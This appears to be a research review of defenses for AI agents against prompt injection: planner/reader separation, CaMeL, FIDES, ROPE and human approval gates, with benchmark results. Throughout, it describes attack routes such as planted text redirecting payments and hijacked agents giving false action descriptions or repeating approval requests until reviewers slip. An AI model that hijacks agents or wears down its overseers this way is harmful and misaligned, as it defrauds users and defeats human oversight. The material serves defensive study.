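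Ma and colleagues report that Progent causes a loss of up to 7 points, which is right for four of the models, but the loss on DeepSeek was more than 10. DRIFT caused a loss of 18 points on GPT-4o-mini, where its developers had measured just 6, and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. The losses were even larger on DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini was the only model on which DRIFT helped, and the gain was slight.

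The losses depend on the type of task. With DRIFT, the Claude agent completed 12 of the 16 bank tasks, up from 9 without it, but only 8 of the 21 Slack tasks, down from 20. Many Slack tasks depend on what the agent finds in a message or on a web page, so a planner that sees only the request has little information to plan with. Progent had the same difficulty when its policy couldn't change. In its developers' tests, the agent completed 61.9% of Slack tasks with the first policy alone and 90.5% with updates.

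Some of this drop in completed tasks comes from how researchers run the tests. When DRIFT would ask the user about an unplanned call, Li and colleagues count the call as refused because the benchmark has no user. A real user might approve the call, and the agent would then finish more tasks but interrupt the user more often.

Both defenses perform much worse on AgentDyn, which has longer and more open-ended tasks. Progent reduced clean utility from 46.7% to 6.7% on GPT-4o-mini and from 36.7% to 1.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while DRIFT reduced it to 18.3% on both models. Static attacks against GPT-4o-mini with Progent succeeded 15.2% of the time, which is higher than the 6.7% of user tasks the agent completed when it wasn't under attack.

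Both defenses also slow the agent down or use more computing. With Progent's first version, an average AgentDojo task took 13.25 seconds, up from 4.5 for the agent alone. Updating the policy took 7.2 seconds of that, writing the first policy took 1.55, and the code that checks the calls took 0.002. DRIFT used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. If requests spell out what the agent should do, a developer can turn Progent's updates off, which avoids most of the delay and removes the part of Progent that reads the attacker's text.

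## Separating the planner from untrusted content

Progent and DRIFT both let a model read the attacker's text during the run, which makes attacks possible. Stricter designs either keep outside text away from the model that chooses the actions or check where each value came from before the agent uses it.

### The dual-model proposal

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two language models, a planner and a reader. The planner receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside text. The reader processes emails and web pages but has no tools. Willison assumed that an injection could take over the reader at any moment.

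Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, carries data between the two. If a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the planner requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it under a name such as $VAR1. The planner, which sees only that name, asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the reader and stores the summary as $VAR2. The planner then tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user, without having read any of the email.

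Willison allowed the reader's answer to go to the planner only if code confirms that it belongs to a fixed set of categories, because a label such as "invoice" cannot contain an instruction.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. One programming mistake that passes outside text to the planner would undo the protection. The user also sees the reader's output, so an attacker can still use planted text to try to persuade the user to do something unwise.

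To pay the bill, the planner would have the controller open the file, ask the reader for the account and the amount, and send the payment. A planted instruction to make an extra transfer reaches only the reader, which can't make payments. But the reader also extracts the account, so if the planted text causes it to return the attacker's account as the supplier's new one, the payment goes to the attacker. The planner can't detect the change because it receives only a variable name.

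"Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the 2025 Google DeepMind paper that introduced CaMeL, describes how an attacker can still interfere when the planner never sees untrusted content. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The plan is safe, but anyone who can write in the notes can influence which address the model reading them returns.

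### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL keeps the planner and the reader and adds a record of where each value came from. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how it works. The steps are easiest to follow using the bill example.

1. The planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. It has seen nothing except the request and descriptions of the tools.
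2. A purpose-built interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a line needs information from outside text, the interpreter gives that text to the reader, which must answer in a set format.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags on the arguments with a policy. It then runs the call, blocks it or asks the user.

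A simplified program for the bill has three lines:

```
bill = read_file("bill.txt")
details = ask_reader("Find the account and the amount", bill)
send_money(to=details.account, amount=details.amount)
```

The added transfer fails whether or not the reader detects the attack, because the program contains one payment and nothing in the file can add another.

The changed payee reaches the policy check. The genuine and false accounts carry the same tag because both come from the file, so the result depends on the policy's rule for values with that tag.

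| Policy for payments | Without an attack | With a changed payee |
|---|---|---|
| Allow any account found in the file | The supplier gets the money | The attacker gets the money |
| Allow only accounts on the user's own list | A listed supplier gets the money; a new one doesn't | The payment fails |
| Ask the user about any account not on the list | A new supplier gets the money if the user approves | The user has to spot the false account |

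The tag can show that the agent is about to send money based on information from an untrusted source, but someone still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

The split can also help protect privacy. Extracting an account number is easier than writing a program, so a small model on the user's own computer could act as the reader. The company that runs the planner would then never receive the user's files.

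### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, which shares a first author with CaMeL. According to Narisetty and colleagues, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of tasks under attack with CaMeL and 84% without it, and no injection covered by the design's threat model succeeded. Some accounts give 67%, the figure from an earlier version of the CaMeL paper. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

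AutoDojo used the developers' own code and policies and measured a much larger loss of utility. The static attack success rate comes before the adaptive one.

| Model | Attack success with CaMeL | Clean utility, no defense | Clean utility with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% / 0.0% | 66.7% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% / 0.3% | 63.2% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 0.8% / 0.5% | 89.5% | 38.6% |
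| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.8% / 1.8% | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% / 0.5% | 70.2% | 40.4% |

Ma and colleagues call CaMeL the most effective defense overall, but it also reduced clean utility the most on four of the five models. The exception was GPT-5.4-mini, where PIGuard, Protect AI's detector and DRIFT each reduced it slightly more. CaMeL's security advantage is clearest on the models that are easiest to hijack.

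No attack on CaMeL succeeded in the bank or Slack settings with any model. This is good evidence that rewording an injection doesn't help against CaMeL, as expected from its design. It is weaker evidence that CaMeL would stop an attacker who studies its policies and looks for a harmful call they allow. AutoDojo's attacker refines attempts that partly work, so it has little to build on when every attempt scores zero.

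The loss of utility seems to have two causes, one of which is probably that weaker models struggle to write a working program without seeing the data. In the travel setting, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed as many tasks with CaMeL as without it, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 13 of the 20 tasks to 2. This part of the loss should shrink as models improve.

The bank and Slack results are less encouraging. On the bank tasks, every model completed 6 or 7 of 16 with CaMeL, even though DeepSeek had completed 15 without it. On Slack, no model completed more than 9 of 21. Many of these tasks can't be planned in advance, which also limited DRIFT on Slack.

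In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) found that such tasks make up about 43% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks and 44% of its bank tasks, but only 10% of its travel tasks and 5% of its office workspace tasks. AutoDojo leaves out the workspace tasks, which may partly explain why the losses it reports are so much larger than those CaMeL's developers reported. The developers' use of a strong reasoning model probably explains some of the remaining difference.

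### FIDES: labels on data and on the conversation

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, designed a more flexible system called FIDES. Its planner chooses one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does, instead of writing the whole program in advance. Each piece of data has a label that records whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the software works out the new label with two rules:

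the result is trusted only if x and y are both trusted

readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

The conversation also has a label. Once the planner has read an untrusted sentence, the software treats everything the planner produces afterward as untrusted, and the policy can block consequential actions such as payments. To avoid this where possible, FIDES stores untrusted values under variable names, as in Willison's design, but still shows the planner the trusted ones.

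Sometimes the planner needs to know something about a hidden value. If a user asks the agent to create a calendar event whenever an email requests a meeting, the reader can check each email and return only yes or no. An attacker who controls the email can make that answer wrong and cause an unwanted event, but a yes or no can't carry a new instruction to the planner. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo test because few of the tasks needed it.

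#### The AgentDojo test

With GPT-4o and AgentDojo's static attack, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent. FIDES allowed 21 with its policies switched off and none with them on. AgentDojo's scoring code recorded three successes against the full system, all in the Slack setting, but the researchers reviewed the recorded successes by hand and excluded those in which the software had blocked the call or the policy allowed the action. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policies, though some may have caused actions the policies allowed.

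Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if AgentDojo contained an attack that used it. A company labeling its own data wouldn't have this advantage, because it has no list of the fields where attackers will write.

The paper's headline utility result is that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner under the same restrictions. Averaged over the four settings, an unrestricted GPT-4o agent completed about 84% of tasks. With the policies added, it completed 42%, and FIDES completed 50%. FIDES therefore recovers only a small part of the loss caused by the policies, though its lead over the restricted planner grew to 16 points with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model.

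For the bill, the protection depends on the policy in force. The policies in this test checked whether untrusted text had influenced the choice of tool call, but not whether the arguments were trustworthy. They would stop the added transfer, but if the planner passed the reader's answer to the payment tool without reading it, they would not stop the changed payee. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could also require trusted arguments, but it would block payment to the genuine account in the file too.

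### ROPE: checking the source of each argument

Hiding data from the planner can cause new mistakes. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes one in a run with no attacker. The agent used PFI, a defense that replaces outside values with placeholders. The user asked it to send some access keys to a colleague whose email address was in the inbox. The planner saw only a placeholder for the address, so it made up an address and sent the keys there.

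ROPE doesn't separate the planner from outside text. The agent reads everything and chooses its own steps, and ordinary code checks the sensitive arguments of each call that would change something. Before the run, a language model reads the user's request and trusted facts about the account, and chooses a rule for each sensitive argument. These are the main rules, applied to a payee:

| Rule | Accounts the code accepts |
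|---|---|
| Request | Accounts in the user's request |
| Named source | The same, plus accounts in content from a sender the user named, if the platform has verified the sender's identity |
| Records | Accounts in the user's request or in the user's own records, such as past payments |
| Free | Any account |

If Accepted(p) stands for the values that the rule for argument p accepts at that point in the run, the code allows a call only when

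value(p) ∈ Accepted(p) for every sensitive argument p

The value has to appear whole in an accepted source, so an account number that is only part of a longer number doesn't count.

Under the first three rules, the code blocks both the added transfer and the changed payee, because the attacker's account appears only in the file. It also blocks the genuine bill, because the supplier's account appears only in the file too, unless the user has paid that supplier before and the records rule applies. Naming the file in the request doesn't help, because the platform can't verify who wrote each line.

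Ma, Xiao and colleagues report a failure of this kind with no attack present. A user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The code blocked the payment because the payee's account appeared only in the bill. It could have accepted the account if the supplier had sent the bill from a verified email address that the user named.

#### ROPE's results

Across AgentDojo's bank, Slack and travel settings, static attacks against ROPE succeeded between 3.7% and 4.6% of the time on three models. AutoDojo's adaptive attack succeeded between 2.8% and 5.0% of the time, and neither kind of attack ever succeeded in the bank setting. ROPE is somewhat less secure than CaMeL on this benchmark but much more useful. In AutoDojo's tests on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the agent completed 42 of the 57 tasks with ROPE, 22 with CaMeL and 51 with no defense. However, AutoDojo isn't an independent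 test of ROPE, because the two papers have the same lead author.

ROPE's developers also tested it on AgentDyn, where CaMeL completed no tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, 0.3% of static attacks succeeded, and clean utility was 36.7%, down from 46.7% with no defense. AutoDojo reports a 2.1% success rate for static attacks on the same benchmark and model. ROPE's developers corrected three scoring rules that could count an attack as successful when it had changed nothing, which may explain part of the difference.

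These results also depend on the model that chooses the rules. Attack success was 0.3% with Claude Opus 4.8, which rarely made a rule looser than its default. It rose to 5.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, which made worse choices even though it never saw the attacker's text. A developer can have the code ignore any attempt to loosen a rule. This reduced attack success to zero, but clean utility with the cheaper models fell to between 15.0% and 18.3%.

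### What the designs guarantee

The four designs treat the two attacks on the bill differently.

| Design | Does the planner read outside text? | Added transfer | Changed payee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-model proposal | No | The reader can't make it | The attacker gets the payment |
| CaMeL | No | The program has no line for it | The policy decides |
| FIDES, with the policies tested | Only by giving up consequential actions | The policy blocks it | The attacker can get the payment |
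| ROPE, without the free rule | Yes | The code blocks it | The code blocks it, and may block the real bill too |

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's guarantee precisely. The agent makes only the tool calls allowed by a program that depends on the user's request and other trusted information, and each call satisfies the policy. Outside text can still affect which branch of the program runs. If a user asks the agent to pay a late fee only when the bill is overdue, a false due date could trigger the payment, but it couldn't add a step that isn't in the program.

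ROPE's guarantee covers arguments whose rule names a source. No value reaches such an argument if it appears only in text an attacker can write, and rewording the planted text can't change the decision about a given value. Ma, Xiao and colleagues prove this under three assumptions:

- The platform's record of who wrote what is correct.
- The user's records contain no values from attackers.
- The list of sensitive tools and arguments is complete.

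If someone leaves an argument off the list, the guarantee doesn't apply to that argument.

All these guarantees assume that the user's request is trustworthy and that the tools and the checking software work correctly. That leaves several gaps.

#### Side channels

An observer can sometimes infer private information that an agent never sends anywhere, because the order or timing of the agent's actions may depend on what it has read. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers demonstrated such side channels against their own system. FIDES has the same limit by design, since it restricts direct flows of data but not what an observer could infer from the sequence of tool calls. Its formal model also leaves out timing.

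Costa and colleagues deliberately chose this weaker guarantee. To rule out indirect flows, the software would in effect have to stop the agent from taking any action outsiders can observe after it has read something private. In the bill example, these flows threaten the user's privacy more than their money.

#### Wrong labels and wrong policies

Code that tracks provenance can only be as accurate as the labels it starts with. Narisetty and colleagues point out that these systems generally treat the user's message as trusted, so the labels are wrong if someone tricks the user into pasting in hostile text. They also report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. Treating it as untrusted would be safer but would block more tasks.

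Correct labels don't help if the policy allows too much. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain the policies, and that people stop reading approval requests when they get too many. Willison welcomed the design as the first credible mitigation that doesn't rely on more AI, but he was nervous about relying on users this way, and admitted to having trouble with security policies himself after two decades of work in the field.

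Even a value from a trusted source can be the wrong one. If a user's records contain two suppliers, an injection might make a ROPE agent pay the one the user didn't mean. The harm is limited because the attacker can choose only among accounts the user already deals with.

#### False statements in text

Checks on tool calls don't cover what the agent tells the user. If the user only asks how much they owe and to whom, planted text can put a false account in the answer, and the user may then pay that account themselves.

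Of roughly 3,400 cases under static attack, 51 attacks succeeded against ROPE. In the largest group, 23 cases, the agent made no harmful tool call, but its reply recommended a hotel that the attacker was promoting. In 21 cases, the agent sent harmful content, such as a phishing link, to a recipient that the code correctly accepted. In the other 7, the user had let text that an attacker could write entirely determine a sensitive value.

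CaMeL's few failures in AutoDojo were all in the travel setting, which includes the hotel task, so they may well be of the same kind, though Ma and colleagues don't classify them.

### A catalog of restricted designs

In 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cataloged designs like these as patterns for building agents. As quoted in Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while both the agents and their defenses depend on current language models. They ask instead which useful agents developers can build if they deliberately keep those agents from doing arbitrary tasks.

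The patterns differ in how much they restrict the agent. In the strictest pattern, the model only selects from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. Others fix the plan before the agent reads any untrusted content, or use Willison's two-model design. The catalog applies the patterns to ten case studies, from simple assistants for operating a computer to software engineering agents.

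This approach fits the test results better than adding one strong defense to any agent. An assistant that pays the same six suppliers every month would lose little under a strict payee rule, since the user could list all six accounts, but one that carries out whatever a shared to-do list contains would lose most of its purpose under a similarly strict rule.

### Several agents working together

CaMeL protects a single agent, but companies increasingly have one agent delegate work to others. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't necessarily protect the group.

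The problem arises when one agent passes work to another. Suppose one agent reads bills, a second makes payments, and a coordinator connects them. The coordinator's software records that the text of a bill is untrusted. But if the coordinator includes that text in a written instruction to the payment agent, the payment agent treats the whole instruction as its user's request. Its planner can then include an attacker's words from the bill in the program it writes.

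Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, all running CaMeL on GPT-5.2, whose task was to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. Text planted in the applicant database made the last agent also email the summary to an outsider. They also proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, the guarantee fails for any such group of agents with a tool that returns untrusted text.

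Multi-CaMeL gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions written from trusted information to the next agent's planner. The other carries values from outside text, along with their tags. The planner can refer to these values but can't read them. This extends the separation Willison proposed within a single assistant to the messages between agents.

The researchers tested the design on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defense, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark's attacks therefore rarely exploited the gap between agents. The demonstration and the proof are better reasons to close that gap than the 0.2-point difference. Agents also completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop was modest on the strongest models.

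None of the agents in these tests had a security policy, because Peters-Gill and colleagues wanted to study only whether an attacker could change the sequence of actions. The 0.0% result is therefore evidence only about attacks that change that sequence, such as the added transfer. A group of payment agents would still need a rule about payees, which the last agent could apply using the tags that multi-CaMeL passes from one agent to the next.

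## Human confirmation before an action

A confirmation gate pauses an agent during a run to ask the user for approval. CaMeL, for example, can ask whether to make a payment when the account number comes from an untrusted file. Many commercial agents ask about far more than payments. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found that 15 have such a gate. A gate can stop an attack that every other defense has missed, but only if the user notices something wrong with the request.

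### How gates differ

Agents differ in which actions require human confirmation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents and found that they differ even on ordinary file edits. By default, the built-in tools of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot ask for confirmation before changing a project file, while those of Codex, OpenCode and Cursor don't.

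A trigger can also depend on the details of the action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a gateway that requests confirmation when a payment exceeds a threshold or goes to a new recipient. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports a simulation of a gate that requests confirmation for more kinds of action once the agent has read untrusted content.

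A confirmation prompt may show the user the agent's own description of the action, the exact tool call, or a statement of what the action will do. A hijacked agent can write a false description. The exact call is accurate but doesn't always reveal what the action will do. Zhong and colleagues point out that a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

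A user can approve one action or a whole class of them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that some systems borrow the "always", "once" and "never" choices from phone permissions. "Always" is convenient, but it means the user approves actions they haven't seen. Wang, Li and Tian note that these choices keep expanding the agent's permissions, and that nothing in current products reduces them again.

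Commercial products handle confirmation differently. When Michael and Roesner tried five agents in mid-2026, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that its permission settings covered, and users could not approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for the browser.

The action that runs may not be the one the user approved. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls. In four of the eight where they could test this, the action could change after approval. European rules for online payments address the same problem by requiring that the code a payer enters work only for the payee and amount they saw.

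*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a design in which each approval works only once, and only while the relevant facts stay the same. If a user approves an invoice and the company then blocks that vendor, the approval no longer allows the payment.

### Approving the bill

Suppose the agent must ask the user to confirm every payment, and each request shows the account and the amount. A transfer added by an attacker then produces a second request. A user who asked for one payment has good reason to refuse the second, even without recognizing either account. But if the agent requests the attacker's payment first, the user may mistake it for the bill and become suspicious only when the request for the real bill appears.

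When an attacker changes the payee, the confirmation request still looks like the one the user expects, so the user has to know the supplier's account number or look it up to notice the change. Opening the file may not help, since the attacker may have added a plausible reason for the new account. The user needs a source the attacker can't edit, such as a record of an earlier payment or a phone number they already have for the supplier.

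| What the gate does | Added transfer | Changed payee |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the agent's own description | A hijacked agent can describe the transfer as the bill | The description matches what the user asked for |
| Shows the account and amount | The user sees one request too many | The user has to know the right account |
| Also marks accounts the user has never paid | The user has another reason to refuse | The user has a reason to check, but a genuine new supplier gets the same mark |
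| Lets the user choose "always allow" for payments | No request appears | No request appears |

Tying the approval to the exact payment ensures that the money goes to the account shown on the screen, but it doesn't help if that account belongs to the attacker.

### Reports of damage and habits of approval

The largest collection of real failures covers coding agents. Zhong and colleagues analyzed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. The reports include confirmed damage, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions go ahead automatically, and in 31, the confirmation prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. Six reports involved both problems.

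Prompt injection contributed to only 21 of these 290 cases. The reports also can't show how often approval works, because few people file a report after refusing an approval prompt. They do show two ways an approval gate can be present and still offer no protection.

Usage data suggest that automatic approval is common. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't show that people approve without reading. But 62% of users have at some point turned the prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

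Users are much more critical of plans and reject 39% of those Claude presents. They may be objecting to the proposed work rather than to a security risk, but they are evidently willing to read and refuse when a decision seems worth their time. Reviewing a plan wouldn't reveal a changed payee, though, because the plan doesn't include the account number yet.

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for the loss of attention that comes from repeatedly clicking "approve". To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

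The dangerous command did not come from an injection. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would do no harm, and might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most confirmation prompts with an automatic classifier. Even so, the sample is large, and the testers faced a rare dangerous request in the middle of other work, as a user of a hijacked agent probably would. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, though some attacks got past it in published tests in 2026.

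### Experiments with people and hijacked agents

Few experiments have tested whether people stop a hijacked agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026) reports that no earlier study had examined how developers decide on individual permission requests as they work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (November 2026) cites evidence that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. It is still unclear whether people who review an agent's code carefully are equally careful about its actions.

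Two experiments come close to answering the question. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recruited 303 people to complete everyday and professional tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. Five of the nine scenarios used indirect injections, including one in which hidden text in a résumé changed how an agent ranked job candidates. Each participant worked through three scenarios and saw one of three kinds of warning. Afterward, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual.

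With a single notice at the start, 8.6% of participants answered "yes" or "unsure". The share was 20.0% with a reminder beside every response and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced suspicious output. The paper gives inconsistent group sizes, with around 100 people each in its description of the method but 183, 60 and 60 in the results. If the second set is right, only three more people answered "yes" or "unsure" with the alert than with the reminder.

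Alerts helped most where the problem was easy to check. They raised the share of people who noticed something wrong from 9.8% to 50% when an agent answered a question with cited sources, but only from 9.3% to 15% when it handled email. Li, Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to how much effort checking takes. An unfamiliar account number is hard to check, so an alert that only tells the user to be careful would probably do little to help them catch the changed payee.

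This study mostly measured whether people noticed something odd, rather than whether they stopped it. Every scenario also contained an attack, so it couldn't measure how often the warnings would make people distrust an agent that was working properly.

#### Showing the consequence

The other experiment did ask people to approve or refuse actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) opens with a case where each step looks harmless. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Text planted in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and a person can tell only from the earlier steps that the report contains what the user said not to send.

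Their interface shows the user's original restriction, the exact action and a sentence describing its consequence, in this case that the attachment contains rows from the full invoices. The software that tracks the files supplies that sentence, so a hijacked agent can't write it. The user can also open the recorded steps behind the sentence.

The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious, and divided them among four interfaces.

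| What the volunteers saw | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

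Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The consequence statement may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjusting for other factors, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The study had only 20 people per interface, and the results are consistent with the statement making no difference.

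The statement also has to be right. In a separate test without human participants, the tracking software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and an interface can't warn the user about violations the software misses.

Even with the plainest prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of the malicious requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks were different, but a likely reason is that judging requests was the volunteers' only job and half of the requests were malicious. Someone who sees one malicious request among hundreds of routine ones has much less reason to look closely. The longer decisions would also become tiresome, since 50 requests a day at a median of 33.2 seconds each would take about 28 minutes, twice as long as with the short description.

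Other experiments with people cover related problems. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised a web agent on sites designed to manipulate visitors. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, supervision helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and took more mental effort. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares approving each action with automatic handling and with rules that users write beforehand, over a simulated day of 18 actions. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 16 participants tried an interface for setting limits on what they approve.

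### An agent that keeps asking

A hijacked agent doesn't have to give up after a refusal. It can ask again, perhaps in a slightly different form, until the user makes a mistake. Aljumaily and colleagues studied this in November 2026 with a simulated reviewer. No person approved or refused anything, and the researchers chose the formula for how often the reviewer catches a harmful request:

chance of catching it = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93^k

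Here L is the average number of harmless requests per task, a proxy for reviewer fatigue, and k is the number of earlier attack attempts. With no harmless requests (L = 0), the reviewer catches 90% of first attempts (k = 0) but only 44% of eleventh attempts (k = 10). The chance that at least one of the first ten gets past the reviewer is about 99%.

In the simulation, a fully compromised model kept submitting requests until it ran out of variations. When the reviewer was the only safeguard, the model carried out a severe action, such as changing equipment settings or sending data outside the company, in every run. Removing the effects of fatigue and repetition lowered the rate only to 92.6%, because even a reviewer who never tires will eventually miss something given enough requests.

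A cap on requests changes the result. Once the agent reaches the cap for the run, ordinary code refuses every further request without asking the reviewer.

| Requests allowed per run | Runs with a severe action | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| No cap | 100% | 99.5% |

The exact percentages depend on the assumed formula, in which the reviewer becomes less careful after each attempt. A real person might instead become suspicious after refusing two strange payments. The general result is more reliable because repeated requests, like repeated injections, raise the chance that one succeeds, and a cap limits the number of requests.

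Even a cap of one still allowed severe actions in about a sixth of the runs. When code first checked each action against a strict policy for the task, no run had a severe action, with or without the reviewer. The reviewer then helped with actions that the policy allowed but that could still do harm, such as writing a false report. Review after the agent had read untrusted text reduced the average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a 10-point scale.

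Limiting the agent to one payment request when it pays the bill has the same weakness as a policy that allows only one payment. If the attacker's request comes first, it uses up the limit, and the bill stays unpaid even if the user refuses that request. An attack that changes the payee takes only one request, so the limit doesn't stop it.

Few developers seem to use such caps. Kodathala and colleagues could test for them in seven of the runtimes they audited, and none limited how many approval requests an agent could make within a run. In their simulation, where the person answering the requests was also simulated, a flood of requests always succeeded when there were no limits. With limits that included locking the agent out after three refusals, it succeeded between 45% and 60% of the time.

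### Tying approval to the exact action

An attacker who controls the agent can also try to influence the person or model that approves its requests. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) tested this by using language models to simulate users of assistants that suggest actions without being asked. In three test environments, injections increased how often the simulated users authorized what the attacker wanted, by an average of 34 to 77 percentage points.

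Kodathala and colleagues designed a gate called ASU so that users don't have to rely on the agent's description of an action. When the agent proposes an action, a gateway on a separate machine stores the exact tool call and builds an approval card from it. The card lists every recipient and any amount, and puts the agent's explanation in a box marked untrusted. If the user approves, a passkey on their phone signs a digital fingerprint of that call. The gateway then runs the stored call once and ignores any later version from the agent.

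*Approval Laundering* (2026) describes a similar, earlier design that shows its card in the browser's own interface and rechecks the recipient and amount when the action runs.

In scripted tests, attacks that altered or reused an action after approval always succeeded when the approval covered only the session, and never succeeded against ASU. This protection doesn't depend on anyone's attention, because code compares the approved action with the attempted one.

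How well the card works depends on who reads it. The researchers replayed AgentDojo's attacks with an agent that described each harmful action as the one the user wanted. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when a simulated approver relied on that description and 3% of the time with the card. But this approver already knew the correct action for the task and could compare the card with it. Someone paying an unfamiliar supplier doesn't know the correct account.

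A second simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. With that approver, attacks succeeded 54% of the time even with the card, but only 5% of the time once the researchers removed the explanation. If real users behave this way, a warning label on the agent's text may not be enough.

The team also used 15 language models as approvers. They caught 30% of the attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card. Their lowest rate with the card was 88%, for attacks where it showed a value that didn't match the task, because some models accepted a plausible substitute. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when shown the card, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text.

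Kodathala and colleagues state that none of their approvers were people and that the results don't show how often people would catch these attacks. The 98% is therefore evidence only that the card contains the necessary information. Anthropic's testers also had a clearly dangerous command on the screen, and most of them approved it.

### Asking less often

If people stop reading after dozens of prompts, one remedy is to remove the prompts that don't need a decision. A sandbox does this for commands on a computer. The operating system limits which files a command can change and which network addresses it can reach. Commands within those limits run without approval, and the agent asks only when it needs to go beyond them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

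Anthropic's figure measures interruptions, not attacks. A developer who used to see 100 prompts would see 16 and might pay more attention to each one, but the figure doesn't show whether that happens. The limits are also useful apart from reducing prompts, because they hold even when the user is careless. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), the company now argues for fixed limits on files, network access and program execution instead of relying only on prompts or the model's own resistance.

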